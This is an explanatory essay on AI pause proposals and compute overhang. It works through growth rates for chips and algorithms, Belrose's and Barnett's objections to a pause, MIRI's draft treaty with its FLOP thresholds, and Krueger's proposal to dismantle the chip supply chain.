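# Can an AI pause avoid compute overhang without worldwide control of computing?

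## What builds up while AI development is paused

An AI pause is a temporary halt to, or a tight limit on, the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones. In the best-known call for one, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technology, published an open letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models several of the more detailed proposals made since then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests two options: a temporary pause on frontier capabilities, or a monthly cap on each company's catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work.

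A persistent objection to pause proposals is that while companies stop training larger systems, chip factories keep running and researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, describes the worry that a six-month pause would barely slow research and would not slow hardware at all, so companies would make six months of gains at once when it ended. This stored-up potential is usually called overhang, or compute overhang, where "compute" means the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Critics argue that only a freeze on hardware, research and data would prevent overhang, and that such a freeze amounts to worldwide control of computing. Some supporters of a pause accept that much control. Others think limits at a few narrow points in the AI supply chain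 would reduce overhang enough to be worth having.

Overhang here means the gap between the capability developers could quickly reach if governments lifted the limits and the capability the limits allow. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses nearly the same definition and suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Overhang is a potential that stays unused if nobody ever lifts or evades the limits. Whether it would turn into a sudden jump in capability at release (the lifting or loosening of the limits) is a separate question.

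### Where overhang comes from

The most visible source of overhang is the stock of chips. A ban on large training runs gives companies no reason to stop buying chips, because they also need them to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It also estimates that much of that capacity is outside the top AI labs, so a developer coming out of a pause might be able to rent or buy far more than it owned going in. Gan's model assumes that compute grows fourfold a year whether or not the lab is advancing. A lab that normally spends half its compute on capability research, and that starts a year late, can then follow its original path with one eighth of its compute, or use the surplus to go faster.

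Chips also improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on some 500 systems and finds that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, if a treaty fixed the number of chips but let owners swap old ones for new, compute could still grow about fourfold in three years. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year. At that rate, the same budget would buy more than three times as much computing after three years.

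Better training methods and model designs also build up during a pause. They raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3. The gains are uneven. The transformer, the network design that language models have used since 2017, gave about the same gain as using seven times as much compute, so a three-year pause could contain a breakthrough of that size or none.

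Data is harder to account for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as one of three inputs to progress, along with compute and algorithms, and includes text, images and artificially generated examples. Training environments are also a kind of data. They are simulated tasks, such as repairing a broken program, that a model practises and is scored on. A company can keep collecting data and building environments during a pause, even if it trains nothing large. AI Impacts points out that a deployed chatbot also produces data about how people use it. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include some of the gains from data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not tell whether models needed less compute because of better methods or better training text, so their figure covers both. A separate term for data would therefore count part of its effect twice, but leaving it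 out would probably miss the effect of environments, which were hardly used in training the models they studied.

The last source of overhang is money. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9 times a year and had reached about $7 billion for the largest one in March 2025. Investors who wait out a pause may be willing to pay for a much larger run afterwards. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the pause itself encourages this, because cheaper chips and better methods raise the expected return on the first big run. But money adds to overhang only as fast as someone can exchange it for chips, data or researchers. Where chips are scarce, more spending mostly raises their price. It seems right to treat money as an influence on the other sources and not give it a growth rate of its own.

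### Effective compute

Researchers combine progress in hardware and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation by a computer. A year later it has 2.5 times as much hardware and methods that are three times as efficient. Its new run takes 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a company still using the old methods would need 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match the result. Effective compute has grown 7.5 times, although the number of operations has grown only 2.5 times.

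Over longer periods the products become enormous. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reckon that between 2014 and 2023 physical training compute grew about a million-fold and algorithms added a factor of about 22,000, for a total of around 22 billion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts current growth at about ten times a year, multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for algorithms and then rounding down. (Its 2.5 is growth in investment alone. The 2.5 in Pilz and colleagues already includes better chips.)

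### An accounting rule

A simple rule shows how the pieces combine. Let H be the yearly growth in the compute available for a training run, A the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and R the yearly growth in the effective compute that the rules of the pause allow. After T years:

overhang = (H × A / R)^T

Overhang can be measured by dividing the effective compute developers could use by the amount they are permitted to use. A result of 1 means no overhang, and a result of 10 means developers could use ten times the permitted amount.

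This rule is a drastic simplification. It assumes constant growth rates, but a long pause might change them. felipecalerof suggests that several years of weak demand for compute would also slow hardware progress. The rule ignores spare capacity that already exists when the pause begins. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed. It also assumes that a developer can immediately turn stored compute into a working system, though a company that has skipped several generations of models may have much to relearn. AI Impacts expects something between full catch-up and a return to the old pace. The rule therefore estimates how much potential has grown since the pause began, but it is a poor guide to how much of that potential a developer would realise in the first months after the pause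 ends.

The right value of R depends on whether a policy limits compute or capability. A compute cap limits the FLOP used in a training run, or in some versions all the compute a developer spends on research. A capability ceiling limits how capable a system may be, however little compute it took to train. Under a fixed FLOP cap, developers may still use every improvement in method, so permitted systems get better each year and R equals A. Under a fixed capability ceiling, developers may not use those improvements to build systems above the ceiling, so R equals 1 and the improvements build up.

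If researchers kept up their old pace, a FLOP cap would leave more than half the speed of AI progress in place, based on estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. It estimates that algorithmic progress alone, with training compute held fixed, would still yield about 0.3 points a year. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a regulator worried about a particular level of danger must keep lowering the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year (A = 3), a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 after three years just to hold capability constant. Lowering the cap this way would in effect make it a capability ceiling, which would create the same overhang as any other capability ceiling.

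The table applies the rule to a three-year pause. It sets H to 2.5, the growth of leading AI supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues, and A to 3, a rounded and now rather old estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The last two rows assume that limits on compute slow research to roughly half speed, which lowers A to 1.7 (two years at 1.7 give about the same gain as one year at 3). Whether such limits slow research is disputed.

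| Rules during the pause | H | A | R | Overhang after three years | Gain in permitted effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability ceiling | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | about 420x | none |
| Fixed FLOP cap | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | about 16x | 27x |
| Frozen chip stock, fixed ceiling | 1 | 3 | 1 | 27x | none |
| Frozen chip stock, slower algorithms, fixed ceiling | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | about 5x | none |
| Frozen chip stock, slower algorithms, ceiling rising 1.7x a year | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | none | about 5x |

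A fixed ceiling with no other measures, which sounds like the strictest policy, builds up the most overhang. Even with a frozen chip stock, meaning that neither more nor better chips become available, three years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace build up a 27-fold gain behind the ceiling. A FLOP cap leaves much less overhang, but only because it lets that gain through during the pause. Anyone who wanted the pause to prevent that gain will not count this as a success.

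The last row has no overhang because permitted growth matches the growth that remains. Progress continues, but slowly. Effective compute would grow 7.5 times in a year without restrictions, and the same growth takes about 3.8 years at 1.7 times a year.

Capability rises with the logarithm of compute on the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues. By their average slope, 420 times more effective compute adds about one point, close to the gap between GPT-4 as released in 2023 and GPT-5. Sixteen times more adds a little under half a point, or less than a year of recent progress at the frontier. This conversion is rough because the slope comes from three families of Meta's older LLaMA models and differs a lot between them.

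### How much rests on the growth rates

A is the least certain number in the table. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated it at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Using 6 in the first row raises the overhang behind a fixed ceiling from 420 to about 3,400. The low end of their range gives 16 and the high end gives about two million. Because the result can vary by a factor of 100,000 within one published range, it isn't a forecast.

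Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because algorithms and compute have nearly always improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain came from each. To separate them, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family, which share the same data and methods. They estimated algorithmic gains of 4 to 5 times a year using the first two LLaMA families, but 20 times a year using LLaMA 3.1. They could not explain the difference and were more suspicious of the higher figure.

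Other methods give estimates nearer to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, including Amodei's own guess of about 4, and finds that they agree closely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes an estimate based on prices. Researchers measure how fast the cost of reaching a fixed test score falls and divide out the part due to cheaper hardware (about 1.3 times a year), which leaves about 3 for models whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 2 to 6. In the first row, that range means an overhang between 125 and about 3,400.

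Some research supports much lower estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mostly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000 times over its sample, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed 7.5 times. It leaves out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering and account for much of the recent advance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better methods depend on scale. For very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods might improve efficiency only 20 times, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated. They had warned that some innovations help only in large runs. If gains do depend on scale, the right A for a pause depends on how large the permitted runs are.

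The estimate of H is firmer but not settled. The figure of 2.5 is based on individual leading systems up to early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020, partly because developers have let runs last longer. It also estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit. The largest system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips of that generation, so the leader has grown faster than the trend would predict. With H at 3.3, the growth rate of the world's total stock, the overhang behind a FLOP cap is about 36 instead of 16, and with H at 5 it is 125. A cancels out of this overhang, so uncertainty about algorithms affects only the other column of that row. With A at 6, the effective compute of permitted systems grows 216-fold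 in three years, so progress during the pause would look much like ordinary progress.

Most of this changes the sizes in the rows but not their order. As long as compute and algorithms both keep growing, a capability ceiling on its own builds up more overhang than a FLOP cap, and freezing the chip stock reduces the overhang under either policy.

Under the same rule, a complete halt, with R at 1, keeps overhang at zero only if H × A is also 1. Either growth in the number of chips and improvements in chip quality, methods and data must all stop, or the available compute must shrink fast enough to offset whatever keeps growing. If A is 3, for example, two thirds of the compute must be removed every year. The critics' argument rests on this arithmetic, which is correct given its assumptions.

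A slowdown needs much less than a pause. R only has to keep up with H × A, and a government can choose which input to hold back. By this rule, freezing the chip stock and keeping a fixed FLOP cap would produce no overhang, even with no limits on research, and effective compute would grow by a factor of 3 a year instead of 7.5. The difficulty is then measuring algorithmic progress. A regulator might raise a capability ceiling by a factor of 1.7 a year, believing that algorithms are improving at that rate. If they are really improving by a factor of 3 a year, an overhang of about 5.5 times will build up in three years.

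## The critics' case that only worldwide control of computing would work

A complete halt leaves no overhang only if the available compute and the methods for using it both stop improving. Critics of a pause argue that governments could not stop both without controlling computing everywhere. The two best-known versions of this argument come from the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire, and Matthew Barnett, who then worked at Epoch AI, argued that it might never end.

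### Belrose's two objections

Belrose has two objections to a pause and thinks either one is enough. She considers a global pause unlikely, because each country could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing AI development in secret. She also thinks that enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe (one that ruins humanity's future for good).

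Most of her argument is therefore about the pause she thinks governments might adopt, in which some Western countries restrict AI software but leave chip development alone. She says hardware research is politically harder to stop because consumer electronics and scientific computing use the same kinds of chip. She assumes that chip performance per dollar will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause, developers could buy 16 times as much compute for the same money, and they could use all of it immediately if governments lifted the limits all at once. This worries her because she thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from AI systems with the wrong goals comes from sudden jumps in capability, which leave researchers little time to find faults in one system before a much stronger one arrives.

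Better chips also make existing models more useful during the pause, because cheaper computing lets a model draft many answers, compare them and check its own work. This gain isn't overhang under the definitions used here, because the rules permit it, but it means that a limit on training alone would not stop capabilities from rising.

She also expects people to evade the pause. Labs in pausing countries could rent hardware abroad, the least cautious researchers could move to other countries or work for them remotely, and cheaper, smaller machines would make enforcement harder every year. As other countries caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow, and she doubts that governments would then manage a careful, gradual release.

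### Barnett on why a pause might not end

Barnett, by contrast, expects pressure to prolong a pause. Overhang grows with time, so ending a long pause would predictably bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Governments may fear that jump and keep extending the pause, or loosen it so slowly that the effect is much the same. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

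Barnett's claim about growth fits the accounting rule, under which overhang behind a fixed ceiling grows about 7.5-fold a year. Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the expected jump gets bigger by a roughly constant amount each year. His claim about politics has less support. His examples include Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which began as a three-month measure and became part of a full phase-out, and the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty later made lasting. He also lists moratoria that scientists or governments lifted fairly quickly, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). None of these cases tests his mechanism. Germany, for example, kept its reactors closed for reasons other than fear of a sudden surge in nuclear power.

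In his argument about control, Barnett uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing to conclude that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level system with about 10^24 FLOP. A computer running at 10^15 operations a second would take about 30 years to do that many, and in 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. Nobody knows when methods will be that efficient, if ever. But if the estimate is roughly right, a limit on very large training runs would eventually fail to cover the systems it was meant to stop.

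He then argues that even a severe ban on hardware would wear off. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress could cancel the increase. At Epoch AI's faster rate of 49% a year, it would take about six years. But a ban strict enough to multiply the cost of chips by eleven would probably also close many of the factories and research programmes that make them cheaper, which weakens his assumption that chips would keep improving at the old pace.

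His case is stronger for algorithms. Much algorithmic progress comes from modest experiments and published papers, so governments would have to police what people ordinarily consider free speech to stop it. He concludes that a worldwide police state is plausibly the only way to keep an indefinite pause going for more than a few decades, though he calls this uncertain. He was also unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. His argument is therefore about long pauses, and people who cite it against a three-year pause are applying it too broadly.

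### Where the 64-fold estimate comes from

A commenter in an online discussion of overhang estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. The commenter took Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card to be four times as good as the RTX 3090 at running models, and assumed that three more generations would come out during the pause, each with the same fourfold gain (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

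Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, not every year, so three generations take about six years. It released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in early 2025. The fourfold gain is also for running models on a consumer card, which is a poor guide to what a training budget buys in a data centre. Belrose and Barnett use much lower growth rates than the commenter, and Epoch AI's is also much lower.

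| Basis | Yearly growth in compute per dollar | After three years | Time to reach 64x |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's assumption | 4x | 64x | 3 years |
| Epoch AI's measured trend | 1.49x | 3.3x | about 10 years |
| Belrose (doubling every 2.5 years) | 1.32x | 2.3x | 15 years |
| Barnett (price halving every 2 to 3 years) | 1.26x to 1.41x | 2x to 2.8x | 12 to 18 years |

So the 64 is about 20 times too high as an estimate of the growth in compute a fixed budget could buy. It would be reasonable as an estimate of the growth in all the compute a leading developer might have if its budget also grew. Gan's model assumes fourfold growth a year, which gives exactly 64 after three years, and Epoch AI's trends for the world's chip stock and for frontier training runs give 36 and 125 over the same period. But the commenter then multiplied by 8 for larger budgets, so reading the 64 this way would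 count the extra spending twice.

The commenter multiplied by another 64 for better algorithms, arguing that software had historically improved faster than hardware. This assumes that efficiency grows fourfold a year for three years, which is within the *International AI Safety Report*'s range of 2 to 6 a year. The full product is 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000. Replacing the 64 for hardware with 3.3 and the 64 for algorithms with 27 (a threefold gain each year) reduces the product to about 700.

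Even 700 is too high an estimate of the jump at the end of the kind of pause the commenter had in mind, which would cap only the largest runs. Developers could keep using better algorithms under a FLOP cap, so the jump would come only from hardware and spending, and 3.3 × 8 is about 26. The 700 figure describes how far AI would have advanced since the start of the pause.

### The argument step by step

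Put together, the critics' reasoning runs as follows.

1. A cap on large training runs leaves hardware, research and data growing.
2. Preventing overhang means stopping all three.
3. Each of them can continue in any country.
4. So the limits must be worldwide, and must reach ordinary computing and ordinary research.

Astral Codex Ten makes nearly this argument in explaining why a total stop would be hard to sustain. Suppose a government let only heavily regulated companies own a computer bigger than a laptop. Training methods would keep getting more efficient and laptops would keep getting faster, until someone could train an advanced system on a laptop. Regulators would then have to ban all computing, keep tightening restrictions on it, or accept that AI was coming. In this argument the limits fail while they are still in force, so it would apply even to a pause that nobody meant to lift.

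That hardware, research and data keep growing under a cap is an empirical assumption behind the accounting rule. It is probably right for hardware in the short run. Defending the 64-fold estimate, the commenter pointed out that Nvidia also sells cards for video games and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. Another participant guessed that pausing only the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, but gave no calculation. It is harder to tell how much limits on compute would slow research, and the critics mostly assume the effect would be very small.

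The rule implies that all three must stop only if the pause has a fixed capability ceiling and aims for no overhang at all. It doesn't imply this for a different policy, such as a frozen chip stock and a fixed FLOP cap, or for a less strict aim. Freezing only the chip stock under a fixed ceiling cuts the three-year overhang from about 420 to 27. Critics can fairly reply that 27 is still a lot, but the choice is then about how much overhang to tolerate, and a policy that removes most of it doesn't fail merely by leaving some.

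Whether each input can continue in any country depends on industry and politics. Research moves easily, because people can carry it in their heads and publish it. Chips are harder to move. Governments that paused could refuse to export them, but Astral Codex Ten expects this to slow other countries only a little, until their own chips are good enough. How long that would take depends on how hard advanced chips are to make. Barnett draws an analogy with tax havens, which governments have not managed to close despite a strong shared interest in doing so. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took the fact that many countries built nuclear weapons as a sign that a pause was impossible. David Manheim replied that more countries would have built them without treaties.

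This step also raises a problem separate from overhang. If a country outside the agreement keeps training larger systems, AI advances there instead of building up as unused potential. A pause could therefore fail even if it left no overhang among its members. The two problems overlap when a pausing country can later import what others have developed. Even a country that had stopped its own chip purchases and research would find better methods in foreign journals when it resumed.

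The last step claims both that limits must be worldwide and that they must reach ordinary computing. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a treaty could cover every large stock of advanced AI chips in every country and leave phones, laptops and office servers alone. Participants in the 2023 debate had something close to this in mind, since they mostly agreed that governments would enforce a pause by monitoring high-performance chips. Such limits would still be a large intrusion into industry and national sovereignty, but they wouldn't control all computing.

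To extend their case to ordinary computers, the critics need evidence that people could train dangerous systems on them before the pause ended. That depends on how long the pause lasts, how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous, and how fast training requirements fall. Barnett's reasoning makes it plausible for a pause of several decades, but the critics have not shown it for a pause of two or three years. Their case for restricting research is stronger over short periods, because the 27-fold overhang builds up in three years without any new chips.

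### How the case has changed since 2023

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, attempts to ban it only delay it. They cite Britain's failure to keep industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century and the collapse of American controls on encryption in the 1990s. They treat nuclear power as a different case because countries could give it up and burn coal or gas instead.

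These examples apply more to algorithms than to chips. Encryption software spread because anyone could copy it at almost no cost. Anyone can copy a training method just as cheaply, but not an advanced chip factory. Barnett and colleagues also accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, which is all that a temporary pause requires. Their essay doesn't discuss overhang. Barnett's emphasis has changed since 2023, when he worried that the world might hold AI back for too long. In 2025 he and his co-authors doubted that it could hold AI back permanently.

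Barnett has not softened his opposition. In 2023 he was open to a licensing system for AI, but in undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, he favours leaving AI development alone for now and adding liability rules and economic rights for AI systems later. He sees no other obvious policy he would support that would slow AI down. His main reason is now the benefit of faster progress to people alive today, and he calls the long-term case for delay "weak and highly uncertain". He still regards a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime as an important existential risk. Belrose does not appear to have published a revision of her view, apart from a note added to her original essay clarifying that her two objections are independent.

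A more recent forum post, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, objects to the economic cost of a pause rather than to surveillance. It compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may come to drive most economic growth. One commenter argues that limits on the supply of AI chips would also slow robotics, which needs them for training and for simulating practice data. If so, a limit on AI chips would affect more of the economy each year, even if governments never inspected laptops.

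## The case for accepting broad control of chips, training and research

Some supporters of a pause agree with critics that progress in chips, methods and data would all have to stop, and they propose to stop it. The most detailed plan comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with notes on each. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026.

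The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The halt would last as long as safety requires, which the drafters think could be decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where every decision would need the consent of both. A technical body would run inspections and update the limits.

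### The thresholds

Most of the training limits are FLOP caps. A separate, lower cap covers post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model, for example to make it better at reasoning. Any new training of a model that predates the treaty also counts as post-training. The table shows how long clusters of two sizes would take to reach each threshold with chips running at half their peak speed.

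| Threshold | Rule | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report the run, get approval, accept monitoring | 7 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned above this | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Banned above this | 2 years | under 3 hours |

Developers could train anything below 10^22 FLOP without approval. For a larger run, they would have to hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

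The treaty also requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory has roughly that much computing power. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be inspected, but smaller clusters would have to move into a limited number of monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest. The threshold is 16 because, as the last row of the table shows, a group that hid a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level.

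### Which sources of overhang the rules reach

Registration and inspection control how owners use their chips, but the number of chips can still grow, because the treaty lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track them. A separate, optional clause allows the Executive Council to limit yearly production to replacements and a modest expansion, so that no country can stockpile chips and then withdraw. This may be the treaty's most important clause for limiting overhang. If the number of chips kept growing 1.6 times a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems, it would be about 110 times larger after a decade. Demand would probably weaken once new models stopped appearing, so 110 is likely too high, but even much slower growth would add up over a halt that may last for decades.

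The treaty bans research into more powerful or efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. It doesn't clearly cover a chip that a company has already designed but not yet put into production.

Limits on research are meant to stop people from developing better training methods, which a FLOP cap alone would not prevent. The treaty would ban research that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across many small, scattered clusters, which would help people avoid inspection. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular applications would stay legal, and so would new ways of prompting a model, because they don't change the model. Nobody would check the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP.

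Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it anyway. Methods have been improving about threefold a year. They sometimes improve suddenly, as they did with the transformer, and this could happen again without warning. Someone might also find a very different approach that needs far fewer chips.

If training methods improved threefold a year, governments would have to divide the treaty's 16-H100 threshold by three every year to keep the same level of assurance. An H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so the threshold would reach ordinary machines in about four years. Those machines might still be unable to train a dangerous system by then, because the drafters chose thresholds that they think leave a safety margin. The drafters agree with the critics that limits would eventually have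 to reach home computers if research continued, and they doubt that governments could monitor them even if they wanted to. They would rather restrict the work of some thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, though whether inspectors could verify that is a separate problem.

The treaty only partly covers data. Its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes selecting and generating training data, so companies could not freely develop better ways to do either. But they could keep collecting text and recording how people use existing chatbots. A company that built simulated tasks for industrial robots, for example, could also argue that this was research on an application. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* claims only that the treaty would limit improvements in data "to some extent".

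No article limits funding, so investors could save money to spend when the halt ended, although a cap on chip production would leave them little extra hardware to buy.

If every part worked and the Council used its power over production, chips and methods would both stay close to where they were when the treaty began. In the accounting rule, H and A would be near 1, and overhang would hardly grow, though any gap that existed at the start would remain.

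### A cap 500 times below the frontier

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the treaty's cap. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run was about 2,500 times the cap a year later. The overhang in training compute would therefore exist on the first day of the treaty, before any chip or method had improved.

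Developers could cross this gap quickly because they already have the hardware. At the speeds assumed in the table, 100,000 H100s would repeat the 5 × 10^26 run in about two months. Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could in theory do it in four days. Governments could remove the gap by retiring chips, but they would have to retire 499 of every 500 in the largest data centres, which would stop most AI services. The treaty instead keeps the chips and places them under inspection. The overhang remains, but no one can use it while the inspections hold.

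The figure of 500 overstates the jump users would see after a short halt, because the treaty lets people keep using models that predate it, including the largest. If governments lifted the limits after a month, developers could train systems like those already in use, and somewhat better ones with any spare computing. The gap is more of a problem if one country breaks the treaty while the others obey it, or if more chips and better methods widen the gap during a long halt.

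Such a low cap also needs justification, since the largest runs of 2025 caused no catastrophe. One reader of the proposal argued on these grounds that the limit on unregistered clusters could be 64 H100s instead of 16. Existing laws also use higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both laws impose duties on developers above these thresholds but do not ban the models.

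MIRI gives several reasons for a cap of 10^24:

- Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself.
- Governments can count FLOP before a run starts, but they can measure a model's abilities only after it exists, which may be too late.
- The treaty would take perhaps one or two years to come into force, and by then better methods would make a 10^24 run worth three to nine times as much.
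- The best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons.

The team says it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 will not be enough with whatever methods people develop illegally afterwards. It also says that negotiators should set the numbers. Given how little anyone knows about where the danger begins, there is a strong case for some margin but a weaker one for this particular margin. The same uncertainty could justify a cap ten times higher or lower, and a lower cap makes the gap on the first day larger.

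Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in place might make the breakout time too short. This is the time a country would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to ignore the treaty. They estimate that if governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips, because destroying them would mean losing the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that strong inspections would be enough if governments were determined to enforce the treaty. Owners have to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Grouping chips in known places also makes them easier to disable. As a last resort, the treaty allows cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

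This answer is reasonable for the first few years, when the governments that signed are presumably still frightened. Over decades it is harder to sustain, because breakout would remain quick for as long as the chips worked, and every government able to enforce the treaty would have to stay willing to do so. Limiting production to nearly zero would have been easier than destroying chips, since the drafters themselves say AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and the stock would shrink without anyone dismantling a data centre. They considered banning production but rejected the idea because of the benefits new chips could bring.

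### How the halt would end

The treaty has no end date. The drafters suggest conditions for lifting the limits:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved such problems successfully for years
- broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI project that governments monitor together.

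World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The Council could then loosen the limits by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any change. The treaty sets no schedule for this, but the Council could raise the cap in steps, which would do much to address the gap. If it doubled the cap every six months, for example, developers would take four and a half years to get from 10^24 back to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

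Supporters of the AI Futures Project's rival plan think the treaty's lack of a detailed exit plan is a serious weakness. They also object that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research, which often depends on experiments with capable models. If they are right, the ban would delay the progress that the treaty requires before it can end. Defenders of the treaty reply that the Council could give safety researchers access to more compute when they showed a need for it, and could judge their results better than anyone drafting rules now.

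An unplanned end would be worse for overhang, because no one could raise the cap gradually. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and they list stronger safeguards that governments could add. The United States and China could each install switches able to shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either measure would make it harder for a country to exploit the gap after leaving. If the whole coalition fell apart, though, governments might stop enforcing the limits, and developers would resume training with all the chips that inspectors had been guarding. Members of the AI Futures Project worry most about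 this outcome and report that such agreements often break down in their war games, although this is weak evidence because the players bring their own assumptions.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Krueger (2026) makes a more radical proposal in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Governments could buy up the advanced AI chips and close down the factories and equipment makers that produce them. He argues that the public debate is wrong to treat government surveillance of everyone and letting terrorists get hold of AI-designed weapons as the only options. He thinks his proposal is feasible because so few firms are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. Owners who handed in unregistered chips would get a generous price. Some monitoring of former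 industry workers might be necessary to prevent them from starting again in secret, but Krueger thinks it would fall far short of mass surveillance.

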